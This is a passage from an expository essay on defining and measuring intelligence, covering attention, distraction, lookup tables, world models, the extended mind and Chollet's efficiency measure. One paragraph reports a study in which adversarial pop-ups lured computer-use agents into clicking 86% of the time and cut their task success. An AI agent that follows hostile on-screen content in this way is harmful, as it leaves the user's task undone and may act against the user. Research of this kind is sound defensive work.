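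exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens that *i* can draw on,

where qᵢ · kⱼ measures how well the query matches the key and *d* is the length of each list. The network then takes the average of the values, using these weights.

This operation can have an effect like selection. A network trained on the ten lights could learn to give the seventh nearly all the weight. But it has to calculate a weight for every token first, and no weight is exactly zero. In the standard version, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text, so 1,000 tokens require on the order of a million. This doesn't save processing the way looking at one light instead of ten does. Some variants compare each token with only part of the text, which is closer to attention in the sense used here.

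### Paying for information

The economist Christopher Sims developed a formal model of limited attention in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003). *Rational inattention* treats information as something an agent has to pay for. If S is the situation and A the action, the amount of information used is their *mutual information*, I(S; A), the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the situation. It is zero for an agent that acts the same way whatever it sees. In a common version of the model, the agent chooses how likely each action should be in each situation so as to maximise

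expected reward − λ × I(S; A),

where λ is the price of one bit.

Suppose an agent already knows that the seventh light determines the correct button. A correct press scores 1, and each bit of information the agent takes in subtracts ½. The agent should ignore the other nine lights, because reading them would lower its score without helping it choose. Reading the seventh light perfectly takes one bit and leaves 1 − ½ = ½, which is no better than guessing. The best choice is to read it imperfectly and be right 80% of the time, which takes only 0.28 bits and leaves 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66.

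In general, the best odds of being right in this game are 2^(R/λ) to 1, where R is the reward for a correct press and λ is the price. If the price falls from ½ to ¼, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, which is a 94% chance of being right. If the price stays at ½ but the reward rises to 10, the odds are about a million to one. An agent that makes mistakes one time in five on a test may therefore be doing so because the stakes are low. Time limits can have a similar effect, since they restrict how much an agent can process before it answers.

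Sometimes an agent does best by not looking. If the seventh light is on nine times in ten, an agent that always presses the button for "on" earns 0.90 without using any information. Reading the light perfectly would earn 1 minus a penalty of 0.23 for the information used, leaving 0.77. At the same penalty rate, no partial reading beats 0.90 either. The agent would therefore miss every occasion when the light is off, even though it knows exactly what the light means.

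### Distraction in artificial agents

In this model, irrelevant information does no harm because the agent never processes it. Real agents may process it and act on it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by adding a clause to school mathematics problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the added clause mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five. Such clauses reduced the tested models' accuracy by up to 65%.

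The clause is short enough for these models to read, but they failed to recognise that it was irrelevant. Treating it as relevant may have been a reasonable induction from their training, since nearly every number in a school problem is meant to be used. An agent that learns what to attend to in one range of environments can be misled in another.

Agents that operate computers face distractions on the screen. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang added pop-ups to two standard test environments. The agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average, and their success rate at the original tasks fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did little to help. The researchers designed the pop-ups to attract clicks, so the results show how badly selection can fail under attack but are weaker evidence about everyday clutter. Newer models have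 since replaced those in both experiments, so the percentages describe the systems of 2024.

### Working memory, attention and reasoning in people

Psychologists have asked how much memory and attention account for people's scores on tests of inductive reasoning. They usually measure *working memory capacity* with tasks in which people remember a list while doing something else, such as checking sums. *Attention control* is the ability to keep to a goal despite distraction. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour in which a word is printed, which is hard when the word "green" appears in red. In the antisaccade task, they have to look away from a flickering asterisk. Burgoyne and Engle (2020) call this task "devilishly difficult", although it requires very little memory.

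Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, gave 24 tests to 255 students and repeated them two weeks later. Three of the tests, Raven's matrices, number series and letter sets, measured *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. All three require the subject to find a pattern. Fluid intelligence correlated with other abilities as follows:

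| Ability | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Attention control, older tests | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attention control, newer tests | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Processing speed | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Spatial ability | 0.84 | 0.87 |

These correlations are between *latent factors*, which are statistical estimates of what several tests of an ability have in common and exclude most of the measurement error. Correlations between single tests are much lower. Raven's matrices correlated with the three working memory tests at 0.30 to 0.41. The table also shows that the link with attention is not unusually strong, since spatial ability is related to fluid intelligence at least as strongly.

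Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023) introduced the newer attention tests in *Nature and Measurement of Attention Control*. Scores on these tests correlated with processing speed at 0.90 on the first attempt, high enough that a single underlying ability could explain both. On the second attempt the correlation fell to 0.82, and the evidence was mixed on whether the attention and speed tests measure one ability or two.

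Researchers disagree about whether attention control is a single ability. *Individual differences in attention control* (2024), a meta-analysis of 90 samples with over 23,000 people, reports that 84.4% of earlier studies found a coherent factor. Tasks had an average loading of 0.51 on this factor, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variance in people's scores on a typical task.

In *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty…*, Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025) reanalysed six datasets with a model that accounts for both speed and accuracy and reduces measurement error. The measures of attention control still did not correlate with one another or form a factor.

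Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A person's overall speed on the Stroop task depends on reading and reacting as well as on resisting distraction. Researchers can isolate resistance to distraction by comparing trials with and without a conflict between word and colour, but the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. Measures that don't use this comparison are more reliable and correlate better, though perhaps because they include general speed. Rey-Mermet and colleagues also cite evidence that journals favour studies whose models fit well but don't replicate, so the figure of 84.4% may be too high.

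### Do memory and attention cause better reasoning?

Raven's matrices suggest one way working memory could affect reasoning. *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test the causality of working memory capacity for fluid intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier analysis in which the best performers could find more abstract relations and manage more goals and rules at once than others could. Of these two abilities, only managing more goals and rules clearly depends on working memory.

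Some researchers think attention control is the more basic ability. Burgoyne and Engle report that the strong relationship between working memory and fluid intelligence almost disappears once they account for attention control. This could happen if attention control caused both, or if the attention tests captured some other shared cause, such as processing speed. A statistical adjustment can't distinguish between these explanations.

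Training is a more direct test, because if reasoning depends on working memory, improving working memory should improve reasoning. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews the results. An early experiment reported gains in intelligence scores, but better-controlled experiments did not reproduce them. A meta-analysis of 87 studies found that training improved performance by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks, 0.3 on other working memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on tests of broader abilities.

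This is weaker evidence against a causal link than it may seem, because training hardly improved working memory in general. Even if a 0.7 correlation were entirely causal, a gain of 0.3 in working memory would raise reasoning by only about 0.2.

Hagemann and colleagues did the reverse and used up people's working memory while they reasoned. Sixty people solved matrix problems while doing one of four secondary tasks. Tasks that occupied the *central executive*, the part of working memory thought to direct attention and control processing, lowered their scores, and this effect explained 15% of the differences between people. In a second study, the same secondary tasks explained 40% of the differences in working memory scores. If fluid intelligence were little more than working memory, the two percentages should have been much closer. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that working memory affects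 reasoning but that other factors must contribute.

The experiment supports a causal effect better than any correlation can, although it involved only about fifteen people per secondary task. It can't distinguish the effect of memory from that of attention, because a task that occupies the central executive takes up both. In *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together but Not Alone*, Li and Birney (2026) used a single task to vary how much people had to combine several relations and how much they had to control attention. In their main study, which had 146 participants, they found that the two demands matter for fluid intelligence in combination. This would help explain why attempts to identify one of them as the underlying cause have given conflicting results.

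## Internal and external mechanisms

Legg and Hutter's measure scores only the rewards that an agent's outward behaviour earns, not internal processes such as memory and attention. Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) write that the definition refers to both "internal and external mechanisms of an agent". The phrase can contrast inner processing with outward behaviour, resources inside the agent with tools outside it, or changing oneself with changing one's surroundings.

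A newcomer to a town could find their way by memorizing the streets, which changes the newcomer; by carrying a map, which is an external tool; or by chalking arrows on the walls, which changes the town. Someone who saw only that the newcomer always arrived on time couldn't tell which method produced this behaviour.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else. He starts from a strong behavioural definition, which counts an agent as intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The definition requires only a capacity because a paralysed person, or a clever one pretending to be stupid, can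 have it without showing it.

Block then imagines a machine that meets this definition. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one side replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence of that string. After the judge's next remark, it looks for strings that begin with the three sentences so far, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour.

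Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its replies reflect the intelligence of the programmers, who thought of each one in advance. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, so Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent.

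The argument extends beyond conversation. Block imagines eyes that send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. A creature with such eyes could clearly still be intelligent. Only finitely many series of these pictures fit into a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each. The resulting robot would act as sensibly as a person in every situation.

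### How large the table would be

Suppose an agent can receive any of 10 combinations of observation and reward in each cycle. A table for this agent needs an action for every possible sequence of these combinations, which means 10 entries for the first cycle, 100 for the second and 10²⁰ for the twentieth. The agent's past actions add no entries because the table already determines them. At one byte each, the entries for the twentieth cycle would fill 100 million one-terabyte drives, and each further cycle would need ten times as many drives as the one before. Ten combinations is very few, since even a picture of 10 by 10 black and white dots has more than 10³⁰ versions.

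The table has to be this large only because the range of environments is wide. In a single known environment, most series never occur. For example, a good set of moves for noughts and crosses fits on a few sheets of paper. Across all computable environments, almost any series occurs somewhere, so almost any entry could be needed. A practical worry about behavioural tests is that a high score might come from stored answers. Sanghi and Dowe's program shows that this can happen on a narrow test, but nobody could store enough answers for a wide range of unforeseen environments. Programmers could shrink the table by letting one entry serve many similar histories. To do this well, they would have to find regularities in the environments, and the machine would begin to have the kind of concise representation that Dowe and Hajek asked for.

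The size of the table doesn't refute Block's argument in principle. Block considers this objection himself, and estimates that an hour of conversation would involve roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every logically possible case, including those that nobody could build.

The universal intelligence measure faces the same difficulty. For any agent that doesn't act at random, a table can list the action it chooses after every possible history of up to 20 cycles. An agent that looks up its actions in this table earns exactly the same rewards during those cycles. In the ball-and-buttons game, where the reward for a correct press halves every round, the first 20 rounds account for all but a millionth of the total available reward.

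If adaptation means only that behaviour improves with experience, even the table adapts, since its later entries depend on earlier observations. A forum post, *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, contrasts "glorified look-up tables", whose policy never changes after deployment, with agents that model their environment and adapt. But AIXI's rule for turning histories into actions never changes either. AIXI and a table copied from it arrive at their actions differently, but the difference can't be detected from their behaviour.

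Legg and Hutter can accept this result, because a table that succeeded in every environment would be intelligent by their definition, however it worked. Anyone who rejects this can add a condition about resources. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, and Pei Wang includes coping with limited resources in his definition of intelligence.

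Block answers that such a condition concedes the point, because it concerns inner processing. The condition is also hard to word. If it only requires a machine to postpone the explosion, a table may be good enough for a short test, but if it requires avoiding the explosion altogether, people may fail too.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects the argument itself, holding that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This would rescue a purely behavioural definition, but it requires the machine to behave differently from a person, and Block designed it not to within the time allowed. Block therefore seems right that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence as a matter of definition. Success in a wide range of environments is still strong evidence of intelligence, because any lookup table that people could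 build would fail.

### What a capable agent must know

An agent that can't store an answer for every situation presumably has to work answers out from some knowledge of its environment. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that make this idea precise. In both, an examiner who questions a sufficiently capable agent can reconstruct a model of the agent's world from its choices alone.

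Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that must keep choosing well when its environment changes. The environment is a set of variables, some of which cause others, and each variable has a finite number of possible values. A change either sets a variable to a fixed value or alters its value by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. The agent knows which change was made, then makes a single decision, which affects its reward but not the variables.

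If the agent chooses optimally after every such change and every random mixture of changes, its choices determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for all the variables that affect its reward. The theorem assumes that no single decision is best in every environment. It also excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as those in which a variable affects how much the reward varies but not its average.

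The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent bets on whether a lamp is on, without seeing it, and earns 1 if it is right. The examiner announces a lottery in which the examiner will turn on a switch with probability *q* and otherwise take out the bulb. If the switch lights the lamp 80% of the time, the lamp is on with probability 0.8*q*, so the agent should bet on "on" only when *q* is above 0.625. The examiner raises *q* step by step, sees the bet change at 0.625, and calculates the probability that the switch lights the lamp as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, without looking at the lamp.

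The examiner then does the same with the switch off, but with a chance of wiring the lamp permanently on. If the answer is 10% instead of 80%, the switch affects the lamp. An agent that knew only that the lamp and switch tend to be on together could not place all these bets correctly, because the same correlation would arise if the lamp controlled the switch.

The method still works when the agent makes small mistakes. An agent that changes its bet at 0.65 instead of 0.625 loses at most 0.04 per bet on average, and its choices give an estimate of 0.77. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small losses, the worst-case error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the agent's loss. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well.

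In the second theorem the environment stays the same and the goals vary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent whose actions do affect what happens next. The environment has finitely many states, its rules don't change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals with up to *n* steps, some of which offer a choice between alternatives. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance. If *P* is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, the agent's choices determine an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

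√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When *P* is ½ and δ is 10%, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps.

The proof again uses choices between two options. Suppose pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time. The agent has to push it ten times, and its goal is either to open it at most *r* times or to open it more than *r* times. Its first action commits it to one of these options. They have the following chances of success:

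| *r* | At most *r* openings | More than *r* openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An agent that chooses well therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when *r* reaches 7. The switch happens at that point only if the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, the examiner could narrow the range to about one percentage point.

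The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes reveal nothing definite about these probabilities, because such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they also recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

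Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two variables always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody interferes with one of them. The 2024 theorem is therefore closer to the definition of intelligence as adaptation, although its environments are all variations on a single one and cover a much narrower range than Legg and Hutter's.

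### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems describe agents that already perform well. An agent adapting to an unknown environment can't contain a model of it at first, so the theorems specify what the agent must have learned by the time it succeeds.

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" remains ambiguous and covers learned simulators and programs that generate video, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it in a modest sense, to mean a set of probabilities that an outsider can calculate from the agent's choices. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses these probabilities, for example to plan.

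A lookup table could satisfy the theorem too. If programmers stored a good action for every goal and history, the examiner could extract the same model from the table's outputs. The theorems therefore don't refute Block's argument. They show that success in a wide range of tasks requires information about the world, but not that it requires any particular kind of processing.

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The language model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. A table that stored only moves would have no such representation.

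*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the situation. The agent now has to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half, and its choices would reveal nothing.

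The extension is less surprising than it sounds. It applies even to an agent that sees the same thing in every state, because the goals refer to the real states, not to what the agent observes. Such an agent can reach a goal without noticing. It has to know the relevant probability to make its first choice, but it can then move at random until it has made enough attempts, since there is no time limit. Cifuentes points out that the result fails for goals stated in terms of observations, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less.

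In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average over a set of tests, and derives that it needs memory as well as a model. In a T-maze, for example, an agent sees a cue on the left or right and then has to choose between two bets. Suppose the correct bet succeeds 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, so that a wrong bet loses three quarters of the achievable success. If the agent's memory is the same after both cues, its probability of choosing each bet is also the same after both. It is then wrong half the time on average and loses 37.5% of the achievable success. Any agent that loses less must remember something about which cue it saw.

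Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. A test with a narrow range of tasks therefore supports only narrow conclusions about what an agent knows.

### Where an agent ends

An agent could keep the trace of the cue outside itself, for instance by marking the floor of the maze. Similarly, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that some programs compress their history into an internal state while others retrieve it from an external memory bank, and that both methods are used when the present observation isn't enough.

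Legg and Hutter's framework requires a boundary between agent and environment but doesn't specify where to draw it, and the score can depend heavily on the choice. Suppose an agent has no memory of its own but can read and write. If a pencil and notebook count as part of the agent, it takes them into every environment and always has a memory. If they count as part of the environment, it can use them only in environments that supply them, which few simple ones do. Its score is then much lower, although its abilities are the same.

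The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the body. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that it is part of his mind, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. In their view, if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens elsewhere.

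Clark and Chalmers don't count every object a person uses as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is always at hand, he can consult it easily, and he trusts it without checking. He also wrote the address in it after accepting it as true, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary. They think the internet would fail these conditions for most people, but certain files on a person's own computer might meet them.

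Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that connecting something to a thinker doesn't make it part of the thinking. They also note that human memory has features a notebook lacks, such as a tendency to remember the first and last items of a list best. Robert Rupert prefers a simpler description, in which a mind inside the head makes heavy use of its surroundings.

A defender can reply that the memories of Block's Martians might work quite differently from ours without making them less intelligent. But this reply may imply more than the defender wants to accept. Mark Sprevak imagined a Martian that stores memories as ink marks inside its head. He argued that if those marks are part of its mind, the same reasoning extends a person's mind far beyond Otto's notebook, even to books the person owns but hasn't read.

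Measuring adaptation requires deciding which system to score, though not settling what a mind is. In one of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. Jones needs no skill at chess to make brilliant moves, but the system made up of Jones and the two grandmasters has that skill. A search engine or a stronger model that an agent can consult may fill the same role as the grandmasters, and Oktar and colleagues remark that a program that answers questions with a search engine has no clear boundary.

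An agent built on a language model has several possible boundaries. The narrowest contains the model's weights and the text it is processing. A wider one adds the files where the model keeps notes, and the widest also includes the search tools and the software that controls when the model runs and what it is shown. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, there is a good case for counting the notes as part of the agent if the software always supplies them and the model relies on them. The case for a search tool is weaker, because the agent hasn't previously accepted what the tool will return.

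The surrounding software is the hardest case because its programmers may have put part of the solution into it. If they add a routine that searches mazes, the whole system gets better at mazes, but the model doesn't. The skill belongs to the programmers, much as the jokes in Block's table belong to the people who wrote them.

Testers can draw the boundary in different places for different purposes, as long as they fix it in advance and report it. A company choosing a product will want to test the whole system, while a researcher studying a model will want to test it with as little additional software as possible. Testers can also remove one part and see what changes, as in the phone experiment on long-term memory, or put the whole system, including its tools, into environments that its makers didn't foresee. A notebook remains useful there, but a routine written for one kind of maze probably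 doesn't. For this reason, tests that use unfamiliar games need rules about outside software.

### Changing oneself or one's surroundings

Writing in a notebook also changes the world slightly, and some psychologists treat such changes as part of adaptation. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described adaptation as a balance between *assimilation*, in which a person fits something new into existing ways of acting or thinking, and *accommodation*, in which the person changes those ways to suit it. A baby who can grasp a rattle assimilates a second rattle by grasping it in the same way, and accommodates by using both hands to grasp a large ball. In the Two Coins Game, a player who keeps guessing 1 assimilates the tosses to the theory that the coins are fair, while one who notices the bias and switches to 2 accommodates.

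Accommodation is clearly a change in oneself, but assimilation is only loosely a change in one's surroundings. Piaget took the term "assimilation" from biology, where an organism assimilates food by turning it into its own substance. But a baby who treats a ball as a rattle doesn't change the ball.

Sternberg's distinction between adapting to an environment, shaping it and selecting another better fits the contrast between internal and external mechanisms. Someone in a noisy office can learn to concentrate, persuade colleagues to be quieter, or find another job. Legg and Hutter's framework allows shaping wherever an agent's actions have lasting effects, but an agent completing a letter series can change only itself. The framework has no direct counterpart to selection, because an agent can't leave its environment. To represent a change of job, a tester would have to describe both offices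 as parts of a single larger environment.

Once the environment is defined, the score doesn't depend on which method the agent uses. An agent that chalks arrows on the walls scores as well as one that learns the streets, provided that both arrive on time. Wasps also shape their surroundings when they build nests, but this would add little to their score over a wide range of environments, because the instinct works only in environments like the one in which it evolved. Colvin excluded such behaviour from intelligence because it is instinctive. Chalked arrows and memorised streets are likewise no use in the next town. The agent can reuse only its skill at learning streets or putting arrows in useful places, and a test that covered many towns would measure either skill.

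## How fast and at what cost an agent adapts

A courier who has memorised the maps of a thousand towns can deliver parcels in all of them without learning anything. Another courier knows no maps but can learn a new town in a day. The first does better in those thousand towns, but in any other town only the second improves with practice.

A program could likewise hold a ready-made policy for each of a thousand environments. It would still have to identify its environment, but picking one out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits of information, and its programmers would have supplied the rest. Legg and Hutter's measure gives full credit for this success because it scores performance regardless of how the agent acquired its policies.

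The measure favors fast learning to some extent, because an agent that learns quickly starts collecting reward sooner. Legg and Hutter remark that one could call an agent that learns very quickly "data efficient". The size of its advantage depends on when the environment gives reward. Suppose one agent masters a task after 10 trials and another after 10,000, and neither receives any reward before that. If the task lasts 20,000 trials and the same reward is available in each, their values are 0.9995 and 0.5. If the available reward halves with every trial, as in the ball-and-buttons game, both values are below 0.001.

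### Computing time

Some definitions of intelligence mention efficient use of resources. Ray Kurzweil's, for example, refers to making the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every possible agent has limited resources, saying so adds nothing, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

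Legg and Hutter also argue that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. A rat that learned and solved problems as well as a person wouldn't seem more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Efficiency still matters to them, but they treat getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation as a separate goal.

This lets a machine that works by brute force count as highly intelligent. To plan 20 rounds ahead, AIXI may have to check a trillion futures, which would take about 17 minutes at a billion per second. Planning 40 rounds ahead would take 38 million years at that rate. Wang (2019) objects in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that people don't usually call it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. He adds that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit,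 even if only implicitly.

The rat doesn't answer this objection, because it has a small brain but isn't slow. An answer can become worthless if it arrives late, but not because it came from a small brain. Yet in Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment pauses until the agent acts, so a delay of 38 million years doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Their claim that resource limits are superfluous would hold only if the environments ran on a clock, as a timed game of chess does. A slow agent would then lose reward, and the definition wouldn't need to mention time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's later test moves in this direction by counting physical time.

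### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang makes the shortage of resources central to his definition of intelligence, which he first published in 1995. Under this definition, a system is intelligent insofar as it can adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Its knowledge is insufficient when it doesn't know a procedure that solves its task perfectly, and its resources are insufficient when it can't carry out such a procedure, mainly for lack of time.

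The definition therefore applies to a system that has roughly constant speed and memory and must manage how it uses them. New tasks may arrive at any moment, each with a time limit. The tasks can be about anything, as long as they arrive in a form the system can take in.

"Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited resources, but they are sufficient for any sum that fits on its display. Wang points out that a system could satisfy Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality*, which concerns good decisions under limited resources, by accepting only tasks within its range. Wang's own definition doesn't allow this. Even when a system solves a task, Wang argues, its knowledge and resources were insufficient when it started.

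Wang's own program, NARS, is an attempt to build such a system. It divides its time among many tasks according to priorities it learns from experience. For each task, it reasons from the beliefs it selects at that moment and doesn't try to follow every line of reasoning to the end. If the same task comes up again, NARS may reach a different answer because its memory has changed. Wang regards attention and forgetting as results of this way of dividing resources, so he doesn't have to program them separately.

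Wang also uses "adaptation" in an unusual sense. So far the word has meant that behaviour improves with experience. For Wang, a system adapts if it adjusts its behaviour in a way that its past experience supports, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse.

In the Two Coins Game, a player notices that each coin lands heads four times in five and switches from guessing one head to guessing two. If someone then swaps in fair coins, this player's chance of winning falls to 25%, while a player who had never learned anything and still guessed one would win 50% of the time. By Wang's standard only the first player has adapted, even though the second now wins more often. The first player should soon notice the change and switch back.

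For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a ready-made procedure run by a computer. He thinks intelligence has the advantage when the environment changes, but not too fast or too radically. Instinct is simpler and more efficient in an environment that hardly changes, and neither intelligence nor instinct is any use in a completely unpredictable one.

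This seems right about single cases, for the same reason that the sensible player who gets shot at the thirteenth note isn't stupid. Legg and Hutter deal with such cases by averaging over many environments. Wang rejects this remedy because he thinks nothing guarantees that the future will resemble the past, even in its probabilities, so his definition is hard to use for measurement. He allows that one system can be more intelligent than another by adapting more efficiently or acquiring knowledge in more forms, but doubts that a fixed set of problems can always show which system is more intelligent.

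In a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition of intelligence, which they argue would bring it closer to how we use the word for animals and human experts. Wang himself has sometimes included success in his definition. His book *A General Theory of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability of a system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, keeps adaptation and limited resources but adds that the adaptation follows "certain principles", and leaves researchers to disagree about what they are.

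### Efficiency at learning new skills

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed directly measuring how efficiently a system learns. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise from that experience. ARC Prize, an organisation whose tests build on this definition, says that a system that acquires skills efficiently can adapt to problems its developers didn't anticipate.

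Chollet's formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's does. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill at a task, and let K(S given X) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has X to work from. A *curriculum* is a particular course of training situations and feedback. The intelligence of an agent over a set of tasks is then

the average, over all the tasks, of ω × θ × the sum, over curricula C, of p(C) × GD / (P + E).

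The sum includes only curricula that bring the agent to the required skill.

| Term | Meaning | How it is defined |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Value of the task | The tester chooses it |
| θ | Required level of skill | The tester chooses it |
| p(C) | Probability of curriculum C | Depends on how training situations arise |
| P | Share of the solution that the agent has at the start | [K(S) − K(S given the agent at the start)] / K(S) |
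| E | Relevant information that the trials offer and the agent still lacks | For each trial, K(S given the agent) − K(S given the agent and the trial's data), added up and divided by K(S) |
| GD | Difficulty of generalising | K(S given the agent at the start and B) / K(S), where B is the shortest program that does perfectly in training |

GD, the least familiar of these, is high when the simplest rule that works in training isn't enough later. In the game with twenty 10-dollar notes, for example, suppose a player practises on the first twelve. The shortest rule that wins all twelve is to say "yes" every time, but it fails on the thirteenth. A player who noticed the questioner load a gun might still get the thirteenth right, though nobody needed that detail for the first twelve. For the series 2, 4, 6, 8, GD is close to zero, because the simplest rule for the given numbers also produces the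 next one. The C-test's generator selects series that have one clearly simplest pattern, so solving them would add almost nothing to a subject's score under Chollet's formula.

Suppose now that two agents reach the same skill, one after 10 trials and the other after 10,000. The solution is 100 bits long, and both agents have 20 of those bits at the start. The fast learner absorbs 8 new bits from each trial. The slow learner forgets most of what it sees, so the trials keep offering it information that it lacks, on average 1 bit each. With ω, θ and p(C) all set to 1, they compare as follows with two agents that start with more knowledge:

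| Agent | Trials | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Learner with a head start | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fully prepared agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner scores a hundred times as much as the slow one. It also outscores the learner with a head start, which needed half as many trials but relied more on what it already knew. The agent that had the whole solution from the start scores zero, like the courier with a thousand maps. Apart from lucky guesses, P + E can't be much less than 1 for any agent that succeeds, because the agent must either start with the 100 bits or learn them.

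The number of trials affects the score only through the information they contain. If the fast learner's ten useful trials were scattered among 9,990 irrelevant ones, E would still be 0.8 and the learner's score would be the same.

Nobody can compute P, E or GD exactly, because all three depend on Kolmogorov complexity. They are also harder to approximate than the complexity of a single string. Any program that performs the task gives an upper limit for K(S), but P and E depend on differences between complexities, and subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't give a limit on the true difference. For a skill like driving, nobody knows what the shortest program looks like. The results also depend on the tasks and values the tester chooses, and every program length depends on the reference machine. Test designers therefore have to control prior knowledge and experience indirectly, for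 example by using unfamiliar tasks with few examples, as the ARC tests do.

Chollet's formula doesn't include computing time either. AIXI would score very well because it starts with little knowledge of any particular task and uses all the information it receives. Wang's complaint about exhaustive search therefore applies to Chollet's definition as much as to Legg and Hutter's.

One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that even a perfect measure of learning efficiency would capture everything we mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

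### Adaptation instead of generality

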